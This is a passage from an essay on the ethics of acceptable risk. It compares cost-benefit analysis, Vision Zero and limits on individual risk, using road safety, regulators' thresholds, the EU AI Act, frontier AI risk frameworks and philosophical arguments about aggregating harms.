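The benefit is the number of deaths prevented multiplied by $14.2 million. The authority should take the first three measures, which prevent six expected deaths for $31 million, but not the footbridge, which would add $30 million in costs and only $7.1 million in benefits. An analyst who looked only at the totals might approve all four, because their combined benefits of $92.3 million exceed their combined costs of $61 million. If another road needs a barrier that prevents deaths at $5 million each, as the barrier on this road does, spending the footbridge's $30 million there would prevent six deaths instead of half a death.

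That last half a death is part of the residual risk, the risk that remains after the authority has taken its safety measures. The authority accepts it because removing it would cost too much, whoever bears the risk. The calculation would be the same if the people who still have to cross on foot lived in a nursing home beside the road.

The same method applies to the two automated driving systems in the invented town. Suppose that preventing a serious injury is worth $1.5 million, roughly a tenth of the value of a statistical life. System A prevents 40 serious injuries a year, a benefit of $60 million, and System B prevents 28, a benefit of $42 million. If the systems cost the same, the town should choose A. It should choose B only if B is at least $18 million a year cheaper. The $60 million for A includes the harm to pedestrians. Under A, ten more pedestrians suffer serious injuries each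 year, a loss of $15 million, but 50 fewer occupants do, a gain of $75 million.

### Could the pursuit of zero cost more lives than it saves?

In *Can injury prevention efforts go too far?*, Elvik argued that Vision Zero might increase total deaths. He designed a hypothetical programme that would cut Norwegian road deaths from about 300 a year to about 90. It would be expensive enough to make the country poorer, and poorer people tend to die earlier. From Norwegian data, he estimated that one additional person dies for every 25 million to 317 million kroner of lost income. If one person dies for every 25 million kroner lost, the programme would prevent 210 road deaths a year and cause about 1,355 other deaths, a net increase of 1,145.

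The result depends heavily on how large an income loss leads to one death, which Elvik put at between 25 million and 317 million kroner. At 25 million kroner, the programme would cause 1,355 deaths, which implies that it reduces incomes by about 34 billion kroner a year. At 317 million kroner, the same loss would cause about 107 deaths, roughly half as many as the programme prevents. Deaths caused would equal deaths prevented at about 161 million kroner, well inside Elvik's range. He concluded only that nobody could rule out a net increase in deaths. He thought on balance that lower income causes earlier death, but acknowledged that no study had fully met the usual tests for showing this.

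Norway has since come close to the number of road deaths his programme aimed for, with a little over 100 in 2025. Cars have become much safer since 1999, so this doesn't show what the programme would have cost at the time. But it is a reason to be wary of calling a further reduction too expensive, because cost estimates can go out of date as technology improves.

Elvik also suggested that a goal of eliminating traffic deaths can be read as an application of a general principle of minimising deaths. When hospitals are short of organs, that principle would support a "survival lottery", in which people chosen at random give up their lives so that their organs can save several others. Almost everyone would reject this. Supporters of Vision Zero don't need this principle, though. They can say that designers must not expose people to forces that will kill them, which is a different duty from minimising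 total deaths. Because the lottery saves more lives than it takes, it is at least as awkward for someone who approves any policy whose total benefits exceed its total costs.

Defenders of Vision Zero answer the figure of 1,355 deaths more simply, saying that the policy allows temporary compromises, so nobody has to carry out the whole programme at once. Tingvall himself wrote in 1997 that designers must take every opportunity to save lives unless a more cost-effective action would bring the same safety benefit.

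This is a good reply, but it makes the two positions more alike. A Vision Zero planner who compromises whenever the money would save more lives elsewhere will build much the same roads as a cost-benefit analyst would. The main difference is that after rejecting the footbridge, the Vision Zero planner must keep looking for a cheaper way to protect the people crossing the road.

### When different people gain and lose

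The main objection to cost-benefit analysis is that the people who gain are often not the people who are harmed. Someone who accepts a dangerous job for higher pay gets both the danger and the money, but under System A the occupants get a safer journey while the pedestrians get the extra risk. An analyst who subtracts $15 million from $75 million treats the gains and losses as if they all went to one person. Whether gains to some people can ever justify grave harm to others is a wider moral question, but defenders of the method have several practical replies.

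One is compensation. In 1939, the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed that a policy is an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off. System A easily passes this test. Each of the 10,000 pedestrians faces an extra risk of 1 in 1,000, which at $1.5 million per injury is worth $1,500 a year. Paying them all would cost $15 million, or $150 for each of the 100,000 occupants. Each occupant's reduction in risk is worth $750, so they would still be $600 better off.

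But the test requires only that the occupants could pay, not that they do. If they don't, the pedestrians face a higher risk and get no money, and it is hard to see why a payment nobody makes should lead them to accept that risk. Actual payments would be fairer, but $1,500 is only an average, so some pedestrians would refuse the risk at that price, and small children can't agree to it at all. The town might do better to spend the $15 million a year on crossings and slower streets, which would restore some of the safety pedestrians had lost. It would then be choosing a version of System A with added protection for pedestrians, rather than the original.

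Another reply is to count harm to some people more heavily. Suppose a pedestrian's injury counts *w* times as much as an occupant's. System A then leaves 30 + 30*w* weighted injuries a year and System B leaves 60 + 12*w*, so B is better if *w* is more than about 1.67. A weight of 2 gives 90 for A and 84 for B, while a weight of 1.5 gives 75 for A and 78 for B. The method can therefore favour the vulnerable group, but someone has to choose the weight, and a fairly small change in it can reverse the decision.

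In April 2024, the US Consumer Product Safety Commission issued guidance that valued preventing the death of a person under 18 at $26 million, twice the adult figure. Analysts were to use the higher value in sensitivity analysis, which checks how much a result depends on its assumptions. The commission withdrew the guidance in February 2026 and returned to a single value for all ages.

In its Federal Register notice (2026), the commission complained that the evidence was thin. The doubling relied on a handful of surveys, including some of parents in Milan and Orlando about deaths from illness, not from dangerous products. The guidance also implied that the value of a person's safety halves on their 18th birthday. The commission worried that courts might strike down rules based on the higher value, and that it would seem to be inflating benefits to justify rules it already wanted.

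The complaint about evidence is fair if the question is how much parents would pay to protect their children. But whether a child's death should count for more than an adult's is a moral question, and a better survey wouldn't answer it. The commission said it could still openly choose to give children priority as a matter of policy, and noted that Congress sometimes waives the cost-benefit requirement, as it did in a 2022 law on button batteries. This avoids hiding a preference for children in the calculation, but it means that any special protection for them has to be decided separately.

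Weights don't always help vulnerable people. In 2003, the US Environmental Protection Agency valued the lives of people over 65 less than those of younger people in its analysis of an air pollution plan. This caused an outcry, and government agencies have avoided such discounts since. A similar discount in road safety would reduce the value of protecting older pedestrians, even though they are frailer.

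In 2023, the White House budget office allowed agencies to give extra weight to gains and losses for people on low incomes, but in 2025 the Trump administration restored older guidance without such weights. Income weights are an imperfect way to protect people who are easily injured, because a frail pedestrian may be well off.

The third reply is that gains and losses even out over many policies. Someone who loses from a new road may gain from a new hospital, so if governments always choose the policy with the greatest net benefit, nearly everyone should end up better off. This depends on whether the same people lose each time. Suppose that each policy gives 60 per cent of people a gain of 2 units and the other 40 per cent a loss of 1. If the losers are chosen at random each time, only about 5 per cent of people will be worse off after ten policies, and fewer than one in a thousand after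 thirty. If the same 40 per cent lose every time, they will be 10 units worse off after ten policies and 30 after thirty.

The reply is therefore reasonable when different people lose each time, as in a town where everyone both drives and walks. It is much weaker for people who lose repeatedly for the same reason. Someone who is too young, too old or too poor to drive will probably still be on foot under the next transport policy. Later gains also can't make up for every loss, because a pedestrian killed by a car under the first policy won't benefit from the others.

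### Risk thresholds for frontier AI

Frontier AI makes each step of the calculation harder. Koessler and colleagues think a systematic cost-benefit analysis may still be necessary to decide how much risk is acceptable, because there may not be an industry with similar benefits whose risk limits regulators could copy. They say the analysis would involve deciding how to weigh harms against benefits, how much weight to give the cost of reducing risk, and how cautious to be when all these estimates are uncertain.

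One model comes from maritime regulators, who calculated aviation's economic benefit per death, using airline revenue as the measure of benefit, and applied the same ratio to shipping. Koessler and colleagues point out that this would work badly for AI, since revenue may not reflect benefits such as fundamental scientific advances. The method could also err in the other direction, because revenue doesn't reflect harm to people who never bought the product.

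Estimating the harm is harder still. Koessler and colleagues give the example of a company that accepts a 0.01 per cent increase in the risk that a malicious actor acquires a biological weapon. Suppose the actor would certainly use it and the attack would kill a million people. The expected number of deaths is 0.0001 × 1,000,000 = 100, which at $14.2 million each comes to $1.42 billion. A company might plausibly argue that a leading model is worth more than that to society. But if the true increase in risk is 0.1 per cent, the expected harm is $14.2 billion, and there is little past data to show which estimate is right.

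The company also benefits from a low risk estimate. Setting a limit in advance makes it harder for the company to decide later that whatever risk its model poses is acceptable, but it also strengthens the motive to produce a low estimate. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that developers use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds. For now, they recommend relying mainly on the capability thresholds, because testing what a model can do is easier than estimating how many people it will harm. They think regulators have the most legitimacy to decide how much risk is acceptable.

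They also observe that risk thresholds draw mostly on the principle of utility, which puts general welfare ahead of individual liberties. Thresholds reflect other principles, such as fairness, only if regulators design them to. For example, a limit of 100 expected deaths is the same whether the risk is spread evenly across the world or falls on the residents of one city.

The policies that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published by 2024 set thresholds for capabilities in areas such as biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, persuasion and autonomy. According to Koessler and colleagues, developers mostly asked whether a capability could cause large-scale harm, and paid less attention to how likely that harm was. Such thresholds also don't specify whose risk counts. Google came closer to a cost-benefit rule in 2018, when it committed to proceed with a materially risky application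 only if it believed the benefits substantially outweighed the risks. But it didn't specify how to compare a benefit to one group with a risk to another.

### Acceptable risk under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act combines a flexible test of acceptable risk with some outright bans. The European Commission's *Article 9* reproduces the Act's risk-management rule as amended in July 2026. Providers of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and eliminate or reduce them through design as far as is technically feasible. The remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable", both for each hazard and for the system overall.

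The Act requires providers to reduce risk as far as is technically feasible, so they can't simply stop when the next measure costs more than it saves, as they could under cost-benefit analysis, although the Act also calls for "an appropriate balance" in how they meet its requirements. It gives no figure for acceptable risk and no method for adding up harm to different people. The risk from each hazard must be acceptable, so a provider can't hide one serious danger among several small ones. The Act has no matching requirement for each group of people, so a provider could judge a hazard acceptable on average even if the harm fell mainly on a few people.

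The Act partly addresses this by separately requiring providers to consider whether a high-risk system is likely to have an adverse impact on people under 18 and, as appropriate, on other vulnerable groups. A provider that ignored children would break this rule, but one that considered them and decided the remaining risk was acceptable might not, because the rule doesn't set a stricter limit for children or give their interests extra weight.

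None of these duties applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law amending the Act, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as scoring exams and sorting job applications. For AI in regulated products, such as robot-assisted surgery, they will apply from 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market by then will generally be exempt unless their design changes significantly, though providers and deployers of systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The rules also don't cover every system whose harms fall unevenly. A general-purpose chatbot isn't high-risk merely because children use it, and driverless cars come mainly under separate vehicle law.

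Technical standards could make "acceptable" more precise, but most don't exist yet. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still developing the rest. Until those standards are finished, providers will have to rely largely on their own judgement of what risk is acceptable and to whom.

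The Act bans some practices regardless of whether their benefits are worth the risk. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, lists nine, including the harmful exploitation of people's vulnerabilities. Since 2 February 2025, this ban has covered systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, and that materially distort a person's behaviour in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. It applies even if the provider didn't intend this effect. *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, gives the example of an AI toy that encourages children to complete dangerous challenges. Evidence that most children enjoyed such a toy safely wouldn't be a defence for its manufacturer.

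The ban requires exploitation, so it wouldn't cover every product that is more dangerous for children. A user in a sudden mental health crisis may also fall outside the listed vulnerabilities, if they have no disability and are in no particular social or economic difficulty. The Act's separate ban on harmful manipulation may still protect that user, and the German guide's examples for that ban include chatbots that promote self-harm. Neither ban clearly covers a chatbot that merely fails to notice the crisis.

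## Limits on the risk of the most exposed person

The third position sets a maximum risk that any one person may bear, and weighs costs and benefits only below that maximum. In the earlier road example, a $30 million footbridge that would prevent half a death failed a cost-benefit analysis. Under the third position, a planner would first estimate the risk to the people who cross there most, such as the nursing home residents. If their risk was above the limit, the planner would have to reduce it, with the bridge or by some cheaper means. If it was below the limit, the planner would use cost-benefit analysis to decide whether to build the bridge, as before.

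### A right not to be put at risk

Much of the moral case for this position comes from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, Hansson (2004) argues that everyone has a prima facie right not to be exposed to risk by others. Such a right holds unless something overrides it, and it is difficult to say what can.

Hansson works towards an answer by proposing rules and revising them. The simplest rule allows a risk whenever the benefit outweighs it. This is roughly cost-benefit analysis, and it lets a company endanger one person for another's gain. Requiring the benefit to go to the person at risk would forbid almost everything, including driving, because drivers endanger strangers who gain nothing from the trip. Hansson therefore allows people to exchange risks, as drivers do when each accepts the danger from the others.

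People can exchange different kinds of risk. Suppose a factory near my home makes something that only you use, and a factory near yours makes something that only I use. Each of us bears a small risk for the other's benefit, and we may both be better off. The rule then permits a risk if it is part of a social system of risk-taking that benefits the person exposed.

Requiring only that everyone gain would still permit a society whose upper class lives safely while its lower class does all the dangerous work and is only slightly better off than it would be outside society. Hansson's final version therefore also requires the system to be equitable, so that each person receives a fair share of its advantages.

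A passenger in a driverless taxi will usually pass this test, since she gets the ride and can decline it if she thinks it's too dangerous. A bystander may not pass it. In the invented town, System A makes car occupants safer but raises the risk to pedestrians, and a pedestrian who never rides has no risk of her own to exchange. She might still benefit overall, say from cheaper deliveries, but it's hard to call a system equitable when it gives the occupants all the extra safety and her all the extra danger. She has much less to complain about under System B, which lowers her risk.

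The result depends heavily on what counts as the system. If it is the town's traffic, A probably fails. If it is modern technology as a whole, including hospitals and clean water, nearly everyone gains, and almost any single risk could be accepted as part of an arrangement that benefits them. Hansson calls his criterion preliminary and accepts that it needs to be made more specific. The definition of the system is probably the part that most needs this.

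The criterion doesn't supply a number either, and Hansson doubts that a theory of rights could. He cites Robert Nozick's observation that a tradition in which stealing a pin violates someone's rights has no minimum size of harm. Such a tradition has no obvious basis for a minimum probability. In *Risk and Rights*, Steigleder (2012) considers the reasons for imposing a risk instead of looking for a threshold. He holds that people have a right not to have others impose risks of relevant harm on them without sufficient reason. He also holds that people have a right, within limits, to do things that put others at some risk, because forbidding all such actions would leave them with little freedom.

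A numerical limit is therefore better understood as a practical safeguard than as a numerical version of Hansson's argument. It caps each person's risk, however much other people benefit. But it doesn't require the person at risk to benefit, so a bystander who gains nothing could still bear a risk just below the limit.

### How regulators set the limits

Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, combines a limit on risk with cost-benefit analysis. Its equity-based criterion gives everyone an unconditional right to a certain level of protection, while its utility-based criterion compares the cost of a safety measure with its benefit. The equity-based criterion governs the highest risks, and the utility-based one predominates for lower ones. HSE expects good engineering practice at every level of risk.

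Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) normally treats a worker's risk of death above 1 in 1,000 per year as unacceptable, whatever the benefits. For members of the public who bear a risk for the sake of wider society, the limit is 1 in 10,000 per year. Below one in a million per year, HSE usually requires no further reduction unless a reasonable measure is available. Between these limits, a risk is tolerable only if it is as low as reasonably practicable, a principle known as ALARP.

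ALARP is stricter than ordinary cost-benefit analysis, because a company can refuse a safety measure only if the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. In 2001, HSE valued preventing a death at about £1 million. A measure that cost £1.5 million per death prevented would have failed an ordinary cost-benefit test, but a company would probably have had to adopt it under ALARP.

The limits apply to a hypothetical person. For a nuclear plant, HSE imagines a child who never leaves the nearest house, someone who eats as much of the most contaminated local food as is plausible, and someone who stands at the worst spot throughout a release in the worst weather. Using a hypothetical person also prevents an employer from meeting a limit by replacing workers every few months, so that many people share the danger and nobody faces it for long.

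Radiation protection uses a similar concept, the representative person. ICRPaedia's *Representative person* (2019), a glossary entry from the International Commission on Radiological Protection, defines this as someone whose dose is representative of the most highly exposed people in a group, "excluding extreme habits". The calculation therefore covers people who eat a lot of local fish, but not necessarily someone who eats nothing else.

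The dose limits are law in Europe. An EU directive (2013) allows 1 millisievert a year for members of the public, 6 for trainees aged 16 to 18, and 20 for workers. The millisievert is a unit of radiation dose that takes biological effects into account. Once a worker says she is pregnant, her employer must make it unlikely that the unborn child will receive more than 1 millisievert during the rest of the pregnancy. The public limit covers the sum of doses from all authorised activities, so several plants can't each expose the same person to the maximum. The limits don't apply to patients, which fits Hansson's distinction, since a patient who has an X-ray gets the benefit as well as the dose.

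In 1987, a US court required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to decide, on health grounds alone, what risk from a hazardous air pollutant was acceptable, and only then to consider what further protection was worth the cost. EPA's *National Emission Standards for Hazardous Air Pollutants* (1989) applied this to benzene, which causes cancer. The agency set a presumptive limit of about 1 in 10,000 on the lifetime cancer risk of a hypothetical person who lives near a plant and breathes the highest concentration for 70 years. It then tried to bring as many people as possible below a risk of 1 in a million, taking cost and feasibility into account.

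Two EPA decisions illustrate both steps. The highest risk from benzene storage tanks might have been 4 in 10,000, so EPA required controls that would reduce it to 3 in 100,000. For one group of chemical plants, the highest risk was already 2 in 100,000, and the agency expected about one cancer every 300 years nationwide. EPA did not require further controls there, which would have cost $200,000 a year, or $60 million for each cancer prevented even if they had removed the risk completely.

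Under American pesticide law, regulators add protection for a vulnerable group instead of trying to identify the most exposed person. They typically start with a dose that does animals no harm, then divide it by ten because people may be more sensitive than animals, and by ten again because some people are more sensitive than others. Since 1996, the law has required a further tenfold margin for infants and children, unless reliable data show that a different margin would be safe. If the harmless dose for animals were 10 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day, the usual limit would be 0.1, and the extra margin would reduce it to 0.01.

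The exception gives regulators considerable discretion. In 1997, the EPA refused an emergency request to use a pesticide on cotton after its scientists recommended keeping the full tenfold margin (EPA, 1998). A year later, it approved a similar request with a threefold margin because it had better data on exposure and outside experts had advised that children needed no extra factor for sensitivity.

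*Application of the Food Quality Protection Act children's health safety factor* (Naidenko, 2020) reviewed the agency's assessments of 59 pesticides, published between 2011 and 2019. The agency applied the full tenfold margin to 11 of 12 organophosphates, a group of insecticides. For the other pesticides, it applied an extra margin in only 4 of 31 assessments of short-term exposure through food and 5 of 41 assessments of long-term exposure. Naidenko, who works for the Environmental Working Group, an advocacy organisation, considers this a missed opportunity. Congress made the extra protection the default, but the agency left it out for most of these other pesticides. That doesn't prove children were in danger, since good data can justify a smaller margin.

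### Applying a limit in the invented town

In the invented town, a yearly limit between 1.2 and 3 serious injuries per 1,000 pedestrians would exclude A and allow B. With a limit of 3 or more, both would pass, and A would be preferred because it has fewer total injuries. With a limit below 1.2, neither would pass. Pedestrians currently face a risk of 2 per 1,000, so a limit below 2 would also rule out leaving things as they are.

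If the limit rules out A as it stands, the town can have A redesigned instead of choosing B. Suppose the limit is 2 per 1,000, and slowing A's cars near pedestrians cuts pedestrian injuries from 30 to 20 a year. If 30 occupants are still injured, the total is 50, compared with 72 under B. The designer has to meet the limit, and the town can use cost-benefit analysis to choose among the designs that do.

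To apply the limit, the town needs to know how many people walk and how much, not only how many are injured. It can't use HSE's figures, because those cover deaths, not all serious injuries. It also has to decide whether the limit applies to the new cars alone or to all the traffic a pedestrian meets.

The hardest decision is how finely to divide the pedestrians. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 are frail and suffer 4 of the 12 injuries under B. Their risk is 4 per 1,000, and the risk to the other 9,000 is about 0.9 per 1,000. B meets a limit of 2 per 1,000 for pedestrians as a group but exceeds it for the frail ones.

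In practice, individual risk is an average over people whom the analyst treats as alike, so it can hide who gets hurt just as a total can. Steigleder discusses an argument by Stephen Perry about men who breathe a toxin at work that makes roughly a quarter of them seriously ill. If only men with certain characteristics fall ill, 25 per cent is the rate for the group and may not be any man's real chance. The town could divide pedestrians into ever smaller groups, but it will never know everything that makes one more vulnerable than another, so it has to choose differences it can observe and act on, such as age or the street where people cross.

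### Large totals, arbitrary numbers and high costs

A limit on each person's risk does not limit the total number of deaths. HSE's maximum risk of death for a member of the public is 1 in 10,000 a year. If a million people each faced that risk, about 100 of them would die every year.

Hansson describes a gas leak in a chemical factory that only one repairman can stop, with a 90 per cent chance of dying in an explosion afterwards. The alternative is to release the gas, which would give each of 10,000 neighbours a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying. A rule based only on the highest individual risk would require releasing the gas, and Hansson thinks a rational person might do so to avoid treating the repairman unfairly. But that would raise the expected deaths from 0.9 to 10, which seems a very large increase to accept for fairness to one man.

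Regulators don't rely on individual limits alone. HSE proposes treating an accident that kills 50 or more people at a major industrial site as intolerable if it is likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years. EPA considered a fixed limit of one cancer case a year but chose to weigh the number of cases alongside other evidence, because even a low maximum individual risk could be unacceptable if enough people were exposed. The EU directive requires countries to keep both radiation doses and the number of people exposed as low as reasonably achievable.

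The numbers are partly arbitrary. According to the consultancy Risktec, HSE chose 1 in 1,000 for workers because it was close to the risk that high-risk groups already faced in mining, quarrying, demolition and deep-sea fishing. The fact that these workers already faced such a risk is a weak reason to think anyone should tolerate it. By 1999/2000, the average risk of death in construction was 1 in 21,438, and HSE acknowledges that its limits "rarely bite". Much of the protection below them has to come from ALARP and good practice.

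Limits also vary widely. Water Power Magazine's *Tolerable loss of life criteria from various organisations* lists limits from 1 in 1,000 per year for dam failure in Canada to 1 in a million for new facilities in the Netherlands. EPA's lifetime limit for benzene comes to about 1.4 in a million per year, roughly a seventieth of HSE's limit for the public, although EPA's limit is for cancer and HSE's is for death.

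An arbitrary limit can still be useful. A pedestrian hit at 31 km/h is hurt about as badly as one hit at 30, but a speed limit of 30 is easier to enforce than an instruction to drive at the best speed. The arbitrariness matters more when the options are close to the limit. In the town, a limit of 2.9 would exclude A and a limit of 3.1 would allow it, and there is no good reason to prefer either limit.

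Cost is a more serious objection, because protecting a few people can be very expensive. Suppose a man who lives beside a plant has a yearly risk of death of 2 in 10,000. Halving that risk would prevent 0.0001 expected deaths a year. If it cost $1 million a year, each death prevented would cost $10 billion, about 700 times the American value of a statistical life. The plant's owner might do better to offer the man a generous price for his house, though the man would be entitled to refuse.

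Regulators usually deal with this by making exceptions. HSE allows risks above its limits for exceptional reasons, such as when emergency services are saving lives, and EPA described its figure as a presumption and not "a rigid line". Regulators can also be stricter where this costs little. HSE advises against most new housing near hazardous chemical plants if the yearly risk of death would exceed 10 in a million, a tenth of its general limit for the public. Refusing permission for a new house costs much less than making an existing plant safer. These adjustments are sensible, but they weaken the guarantee. If a regulator waives the limit whenever compliance is expensive, the protection of the person at risk again depends on cost-benefit analysis, though her risk is given somewhat more weight.

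### The most exposed person for an AI service

The person most exposed to risk from driverless cars is fairly easy to imagine. She walks or cycles every day on the streets with the most driverless cars, and she may be old or slow to cross.

*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) proposes building a risk limit into self-driving cars. The software generates several possible paths, estimates the risk each would create for every road user, and rejects any path above a "maximum acceptable risk" unless there is no alternative. In one example, the car stays behind some cyclists because overtaking would be too dangerous. The paper leaves the level of the limit for society to decide, and suggests the current safety of human drivers as a first indication.

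This limit applies to a single manoeuvre, so it doesn't directly limit anyone's risk over a year. A pedestrian who meets 20 such cars a day has 7,300 encounters a year. If each encounter carried a 1 in 10 million chance of killing her, her yearly risk would be about 7 in 10,000, seven times HSE's maximum for the public. A regulator would have to decide what yearly risk to allow her, then use that to set the limit for each encounter.

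Most proposals for frontier AI concern total risk. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) defines risk tolerance as the total level of risk that society is willing to accept. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer a score of 4 per cent for setting a risk tolerance, and called for a stated maximum in each area of risk, ideally expressed as a probability and a severity. Neither definition requires a separate limit for the person most at risk. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) proposes ALARP for handling catastrophic risks whose severity might otherwise seem infinite. But HSE's framework applies ALARP below an upper limit. Without that limit, a developer could argue that even a very large risk was as low as it could reasonably make it.

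A limit on each person's risk would be a poor substitute for a limit on total expected deaths if the danger is an AI system killing everyone. Each person's risk would equal the probability of that catastrophe, so a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year would allow about 800,000 expected deaths a year in a world of roughly 8 billion people.

Individual limits make more sense for chatbots, which can harm users one at a time, but nobody appears to have proposed a maximum yearly risk for a single user, and the EU AI Act doesn't set one. The nearest equivalent to the child living beside the nuclear plant might be a 14-year-old with suicidal thoughts who talks to a chatbot for hours every night. Copying the definition of the representative person too closely would be a mistake, because it leaves out people with extreme habits and could therefore leave out this user.

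The most exposed person's risk would be hard to estimate. The developer can count the hours she spends with its chatbot but may not know her age or state of mind. If she comes to harm, the developer may never find out, or may be unable to tell whether the chatbot contributed. She may also use several companies' products, and her combined risk could exceed the limit even if each product met it. Radiation regulators solve that problem by adding up doses from every source, but AI companies have no common unit of exposure. As a more modest first step, a developer could estimate how often serious harm occurs among its heaviest users and among those who show signs of crisis, and set a ceiling on the rate for each group.

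## Whether many small benefits can outweigh one grave harm

Suppose one person will die or suffer badly unless a great many others each give up something small. Cost-benefit analysis puts a finite value on that person's loss, so enough small benefits will always exceed it. Vision Zero implies that no number of small benefits is enough. Under a limit on individual risk, the answer depends on whether that person's risk is above the limit. Philosophers have argued about this question since at least the 1970s.

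### Against adding up

*Philosophers and the World Cup* (Bertram, 2006) quotes a case from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's book *What We Owe to Each Other*. Electrical equipment has fallen on Jones's arm in the transmitter room of a television station. His hand is mashed and he is getting extremely painful shocks. Rescuers can free him only by turning off the transmitter for fifteen minutes, interrupting a World Cup match that many people are watching. The match has an hour left, and his injury won't get worse if they wait until it ends. Scanlon thinks they should free him at once, however many people are watching.

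This follows from Scanlon's contractualism, which holds that an act is right only if the person acting could justify it to everyone. Rüger (2018) explains in *On Ex Ante Contractualism* that people may object only on their own behalf, so no one can complain that the total benefit is lower. The rescuers therefore compare Jones with each viewer in turn. Jones faces an hour of agony, while no viewer would lose more than fifteen minutes of football. Adding another million viewers doesn't make any one viewer's complaint stronger.

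Bertram doubts, perhaps jokingly, that most people would stop the match. Even those who would may not share Scanlon's reason. They might think that an hour of torture is worse than all the viewers' disappointment combined. The example can separate these two explanations only if the audience is enormous, and people's intuitions about enormous numbers are not very reliable.

John Taurek rejected adding up harms across people, even when each person faces the same harm. In *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977), he imagines six people who will die without a drug. One of them, David, needs the whole supply, and the others need a fifth each. Most people would save the five. Taurek would toss a coin to give everyone an equal chance, and he would do the same if the choice were between David and fifty others.

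Taurek starts from the claim that if David owned the drug, he could keep it without wronging anyone. He argues that if David may put his own survival first, anyone else with no special duty to the five may also choose to save David. He concludes that nobody has to save the five merely because there are more of them. When someone says that five deaths are worse than one, Taurek has David ask, "Worse for whom?" Nobody would lose five lives, since each of the five would lose only his own. Someone rescuing equally valuable objects from a fire should save as many as possible, but Taurek thinks people matter differently, because of what each loss means to the person who suffers it.

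In *Innumerate Ethics*, Parfit (1978) replies that David may keep the drug because the life at stake is his own. A stranger who holds the drug loses nothing either way, so he doesn't have David's excuse. Parfit makes the same point about a choice between one stranger's life and another stranger's arm. Most people think that the second stranger may keep his arm but that an outsider ought to save the life. Taurek accepts that the outsider may save the arm instead, but few people will agree.

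Parfit also argues that it makes sense to add up pain across people. Someone who has fifty headaches may suffer more than someone who has one migraine, although he never feels all fifty at once. In the same way, fifty people with one headache each can together suffer more than one person with a migraine, although nobody feels the total. This seems right, but it doesn't show that we should decide what to do by comparing these totals.

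Taurek's argument gives less support to protecting the most vulnerable people than it might seem to. He claims only that numbers give no reason to help the larger group, not that whoever faces the gravest harm should come first. He also sets aside special obligations, such as an army doctor's duty to treat five soldiers before a friend. A road authority or an AI company has obligations to everyone it puts at risk, so its position is closer to the doctor's. When the harms on both sides are equally grave, as with serious injuries to pedestrians and car occupants, it is hard to justify ignoring how many people suffer them.

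### From a death to a headache

Many people who would save the five still think that no number of headaches could be worse than a death. In *Comparing Harms*, Norcross (1997) argues that they are mistaken. He says that one death is less bad than some large number of severe mutilations, which are less bad than some larger number of slightly milder injuries, and so on down through broken and sprained ankles to mild headaches. If "less bad than" is transitive, so that A is less bad than C whenever A is less bad than B and B is less bad than C, then one death is less bad than some vast number of headaches.

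One way to resist the conclusion that many small benefits can outweigh one grave harm is to reject transitivity, the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Norcross illustrates the problem with this using a runaway trolley whose driver must choose among three tracks. The trolley will kill one person on the first, break a million people's legs on the second, or give ten billion people a mild headache on the third. Suppose the death is better than the broken legs, the broken legs are better than the headaches, and the headaches are better than the death. Whichever track the driver picks, another would have been better, and a regulator with such preferences could never settle on a policy for the same reason.

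The other way is to deny a step in the chain. Someone could hold that a death is worse than any number of mutilations, but Norcross points out that one death would then be worse than the mutilation of every sentient being in the universe. It is more plausible to deny a step lower down, between injuries that permanently damage a life and those from which people recover. Keating, in *Principles of risk imposition and the priority of avoiding harm*, argues that avoiding serious physical harm has priority over providing benefits because such harm interferes with nearly everything a person might want to do. Vision Zero similarly distinguishes injuries that heal from those that don't.

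Any such line separates injuries that are almost the same. If a wrist that stays slightly stiff for life is above the line and a wrist that takes two years to heal is below it, then one stiff wrist is worse than a billion slow recoveries. Norcross hasn't proved that no line exists, since the chain fails if a single step does. But he has shown that anyone who draws one has to accept a conclusion like this, which is hard to believe.

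Norcross's other argument starts from speed limits. A national limit of 50 miles per hour would very probably save many American lives each year, yet most people don't think the country is obliged to adopt one, even though the main benefit of higher limits is convenience for many people. Norcross concludes that most of us already let small benefits to many people outweigh some deaths, unless there is a moral difference between faster driving and relief from headaches. Anyone who replies that the country should adopt the 50 mph limit faces the same argument for 40, then 30, then a ban on private cars.

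Norcross considers eight possible differences and rejects them all. One is that road users voted for the system, benefit from it and accept its dangers. But children can't vote, pedestrians don't gain from faster driving, and pollution from the extra fuel kills people who may never go near a car. Many adults have no other way to reach a shop or a doctor. He also doesn't think it matters that the government neither kills the victims nor intends their deaths. He imagines Fred, who leaves a baby to drown in a pond because he has to catch a train with a cure for a whole town's headaches. Fred doesn't kill the baby or intend its death, but most people would still condemn him.

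The comparison has two weaknesses. Besides being convenient, faster travel gets patients to hospital and lets people take better jobs, so part of the benefit is large gains to a few people, which headache relief doesn't provide. Norcross also tests most of the differences separately, but faster roads may be acceptable to people who use them, gain from them and can avoid them, even if none of these facts would be enough alone.

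His counterexamples are children, pedestrians and people who breathe the exhaust, for whom this justification fails. One could conclude that present speed limits are unfair to them, rather than that headaches can outweigh a death. Vision Zero's speed table broadly fits the first conclusion, since its lowest speed is for roads where cars can hit pedestrians.

### Judging a policy before or after the harm

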